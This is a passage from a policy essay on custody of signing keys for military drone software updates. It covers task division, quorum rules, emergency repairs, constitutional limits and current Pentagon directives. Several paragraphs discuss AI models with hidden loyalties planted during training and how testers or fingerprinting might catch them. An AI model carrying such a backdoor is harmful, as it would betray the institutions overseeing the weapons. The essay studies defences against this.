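This power to order transfers also brought civilian custody to an end. After the Korean War began, Truman sent bombs without cores to bases abroad, and in April 1951 he transferred nine cores to the Air Force. President Eisenhower transferred many more weapons, because aircraft on alert in Europe could not quickly use bombs held in civilian storage in New Mexico. In the late 1950s, engineers began sealing the core inside the bomb, so the commission could no longer hold it separately. By 1967 the military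 had custody of the finished weapons. Kennedy's locks restored some of the lost control, because the codes could be kept apart from the weapons.

A signing key can stay behind too, because drones on the front line need only signed updates. Sending them abroad is therefore no reason to give their commander the key. Forrestal's argument about delay is harder to answer, because a force at war might need new software every week, whereas a bomb needed its core only once.

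### Dividing the work

None of the six candidates is good enough alone, but a government can split the job among them. Getting new software into a drone, and removing it if it turns out to be bad, involves at least six tasks.

| Task | What a dishonest holder could do | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Hide a flaw or a loyalty in the code | Supplier |
| Building | Insert something that is not in the code | Supplier and signals agency, separately |
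| Testing | Pass a bad version or fail a good one | Separate civilian agency |
| Signing | Approve a version nobody has tested | Quorum from several institutions |
| Releasing | Withhold an update, or send it only to some units | Military command |
| Revoking | Withdraw a good version, or protect a bad one | Smaller quorum with different members |

The division works only if the drones require the testers' signature as well as the quorum's. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model as soon as its training ends and storing copies in several safe places. The testers and signers could then confirm that they had the same model, although the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that somebody had built into the model during training.

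Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 would help with this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-written change to a function that affects safety or security. Developers must also record the AI models and main datasets they used, so testers who suspected a hidden loyalty would at least know which models to investigate.

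A Senate committee has proposed a robotics command with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could combine two of the tasks that most need separating. Commanders need to try out weapons in realistic conditions, but if theirs is the only test, an officer who wants a particular update can decide whether it passes.

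A government can also weaken testers without dismissing anyone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials did not expect to fill the posts during a reorganization. They blamed competing priorities for the missed meetings, which is plausible, but an office missing most of its staff can't test much. A testing agency would need a budget and staff that the defence secretary could not cut alone.

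Revoking a version should be quicker than signing one, because a bad update may already be doing harm. But if two people can revoke a version, they can also disarm the force. The drones could limit this danger by returning to the last version that passed its tests instead of shutting down. The army would then keep the use of its drones, though the older version might have a flaw that the enemy knows about.

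The same problem is more serious with Forethought's off-switch, because an enemy who obtained it could stop every drone during a battle. Several switches would be safer, each controlling part of the force and held by a different party.

### Five seats, two of them the president's

Suppose five people hold signing keys. Two of them are the defence secretary and the head of the drone command, who both do what the president wants. The other three are independent of the president, and a civilian agency, the legislature and the courts each choose one.

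Under a 3-of-5 rule, the president's two holders need one outsider to sign an update with them, and they can't block an update that all three outsiders sign. Under a 4-of-5 rule, they need two outsiders, but they can block any update by refusing to sign, because the three outsiders are too few to approve it alone.

As a rough illustration, suppose each outsider independently has a 5% chance of being willing to help the president misuse the force and a 10% chance of being unavailable for a lawful update.

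| | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders the president needs in order to sign | 1 | 2 |
| Can the president block an update alone? | No | Yes |
| Can the outsiders sign without the president? | Yes | No |
| Chance that he finds enough outsiders for misuse | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Chance that too few outsiders are available for a lawful update he wants | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The 4-of-5 rule makes misuse about 20 times less likely. It also prevents the three outsiders from taking over the force, which they could do under the 3-of-5 rule by signing a new list of commanders. It is therefore the better rule for changing who commands. But the president's holders could block the removal of a hidden loyalty that favoured him, which is another reason to give the power to revoke to different people.

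If the president can dismiss the outsiders and choose their successors, the chance that he finds enough help rises to 100% under both rules. He has to replace one outsider under the 3-of-5 rule and two under the 4-of-5 rule, so the extra signature delays him only by the time it takes to make a second appointment.

He may not need to appoint anyone. If the law requires "a majority of the holders in office", he can dismiss two outsiders and leave their seats empty. Three holders remain, and his two are now a majority. The rule should therefore require a fixed number of signatures, however many seats are empty. Dismissals could then stop updates but not let him sign alone.

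Legal protection against dismissal helps, but a president may ignore or challenge it. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies whose statutes allowed removal only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. The drones can provide a second protection, because legally dismissing a holder doesn't change which keys they accept. They could be programmed to reject a new holder's key until four of the five current holders have signed it. They could also wait 30 days before accepting the key, as many internet resolvers do with a new root key. That would give the legislature and the courts a month to object.

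Under these protections, an outsider whom the president had lawfully dismissed for taking bribes would keep a working key until four holders agreed to replace him. The president's two holders and the two honest outsiders could do this, but either of those outsiders could block it. Rules that make good custodians hard to remove also protect bad ones, and a government that fears a coup should accept some bad custodians.

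### Repairs that can't wait

The most practical objection to this is that committees are too slow in wartime. An enemy who discovered how to jam a force's drones might destroy hundreds of them before five people had met, read the test results and signed a repair.

Signing can be quick if the holders work in shifts or have deputies with their own keys, but testing takes longer. The army could let two duty officers sign an emergency repair at any hour, provided the drones themselves limited what it could change. The drones would accept new radio or navigation software with only the officers' signatures, but not changes to the lists of commanders and key holders or to the code that checks those lists. The repair would expire after a week unless the full quorum also signed it.

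AI models are the hard case. If the enemy found a way to make the drones mistake a tank for a bus, the army would need a new model quickly, but a new model is also the easiest place to hide a secret loyalty to someone. The emergency route should probably allow the army only to return to an earlier model that had passed its tests, even though the army would sometimes lose drones as a result. It could prepare by having several tested models ready before the war.

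### Can anyone refuse the commander-in-chief?

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, so a president might argue that no judge or commissioner may refuse to sign his orders. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, and Congress once placed the atomic bombs with a civilian commission. But the commission had to hand over a bomb if the president told it to. A quorum that could refuse him would go further than that precedent, and American courts might not accept it.

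The law would be easier to defend if it didn't interfere with the conduct of the war. The president could still choose the targets, start and stop attacks, and give orders through his officers. The outsiders would decide only whether to change whose orders the drones accept.

Even this limit would interfere with the president's ordinary power to dismiss officers. If he dismissed a general in the middle of a war and the quorum refused to remove the general's key, the drones would still accept the general's orders. To avoid this, the president could have the power to suspend any commander's key by himself, but not to add one. Deputies whom the quorum had approved in advance would take over. If he suspended all the commanders and their deputies, nobody could give the drones orders, so he would have a veto but not sole command. He could still suspend officers one by one until he reached a deputy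 who would do as he wished, which is a good reason to require two commanders for every order.

### Who restrains the custodians?

Outsiders who can refuse a president can use that power to blackmail him. Under the 4-of-5 rule, any two of them could refuse every repair until the government changed a policy they disliked. Nobody elected them, and in a war their refusals could cost lives.

Code holders would have less bargaining power if they could only approve or reject updates that others proposed, and if routine repairs needed fewer signatures than changes of command. They should have to explain each refusal in writing to a committee of legislators with security clearances. Staggered fixed terms would make it harder for a group of holders to become entrenched together.

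These limits can't remove the danger, because any real veto can be misused. But two obstinate custodians could only leave the drones with old software, while a president with sole control could use them to attack his own capital. A country at peace should worry more about the president, though one fighting for survival might reasonably give him sole control and would have to take it back later.

### Has any government assigned the job?

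No well-known public document identifies who holds the signing keys for any country's autonomous weapons, though classified instructions or obscure technical manuals may.

The main public US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve many autonomous weapons before they enter service. According to Breaking Defense, these officials make the final decision, and a working group only prepares the papers. The same officials review substantial updates to approved weapons.

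This is a 3-of-3 rule for approving a weapon, not for holding the key that signs each update. The president can dismiss all three officials, so they could restrain a careless general but not the president. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for continuing to allow this.

The directive may soon change. It was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and in June Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but RTVI reports that no new version had appeared by the end of the month.

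The new version will have to settle what counts as a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that existing definitions need only an update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right. This matters for custody because if the rules covered only the software inside each drone, five careful custodians could guard that software while a single office changed the program that told the drones where to attack.

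The new drone command may get the keys before anyone has debated whether it should. Vincent writes that a new command needs authorization from Congress, but National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. Its commander would need the Senate's approval, and special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The officials planning the command have written that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He might be able to assign the signing keys the same way, in a memorandum that few people outside the Pentagon would read. The Senate's hearing on the first commander would be a good time to ask who will hold the keys.
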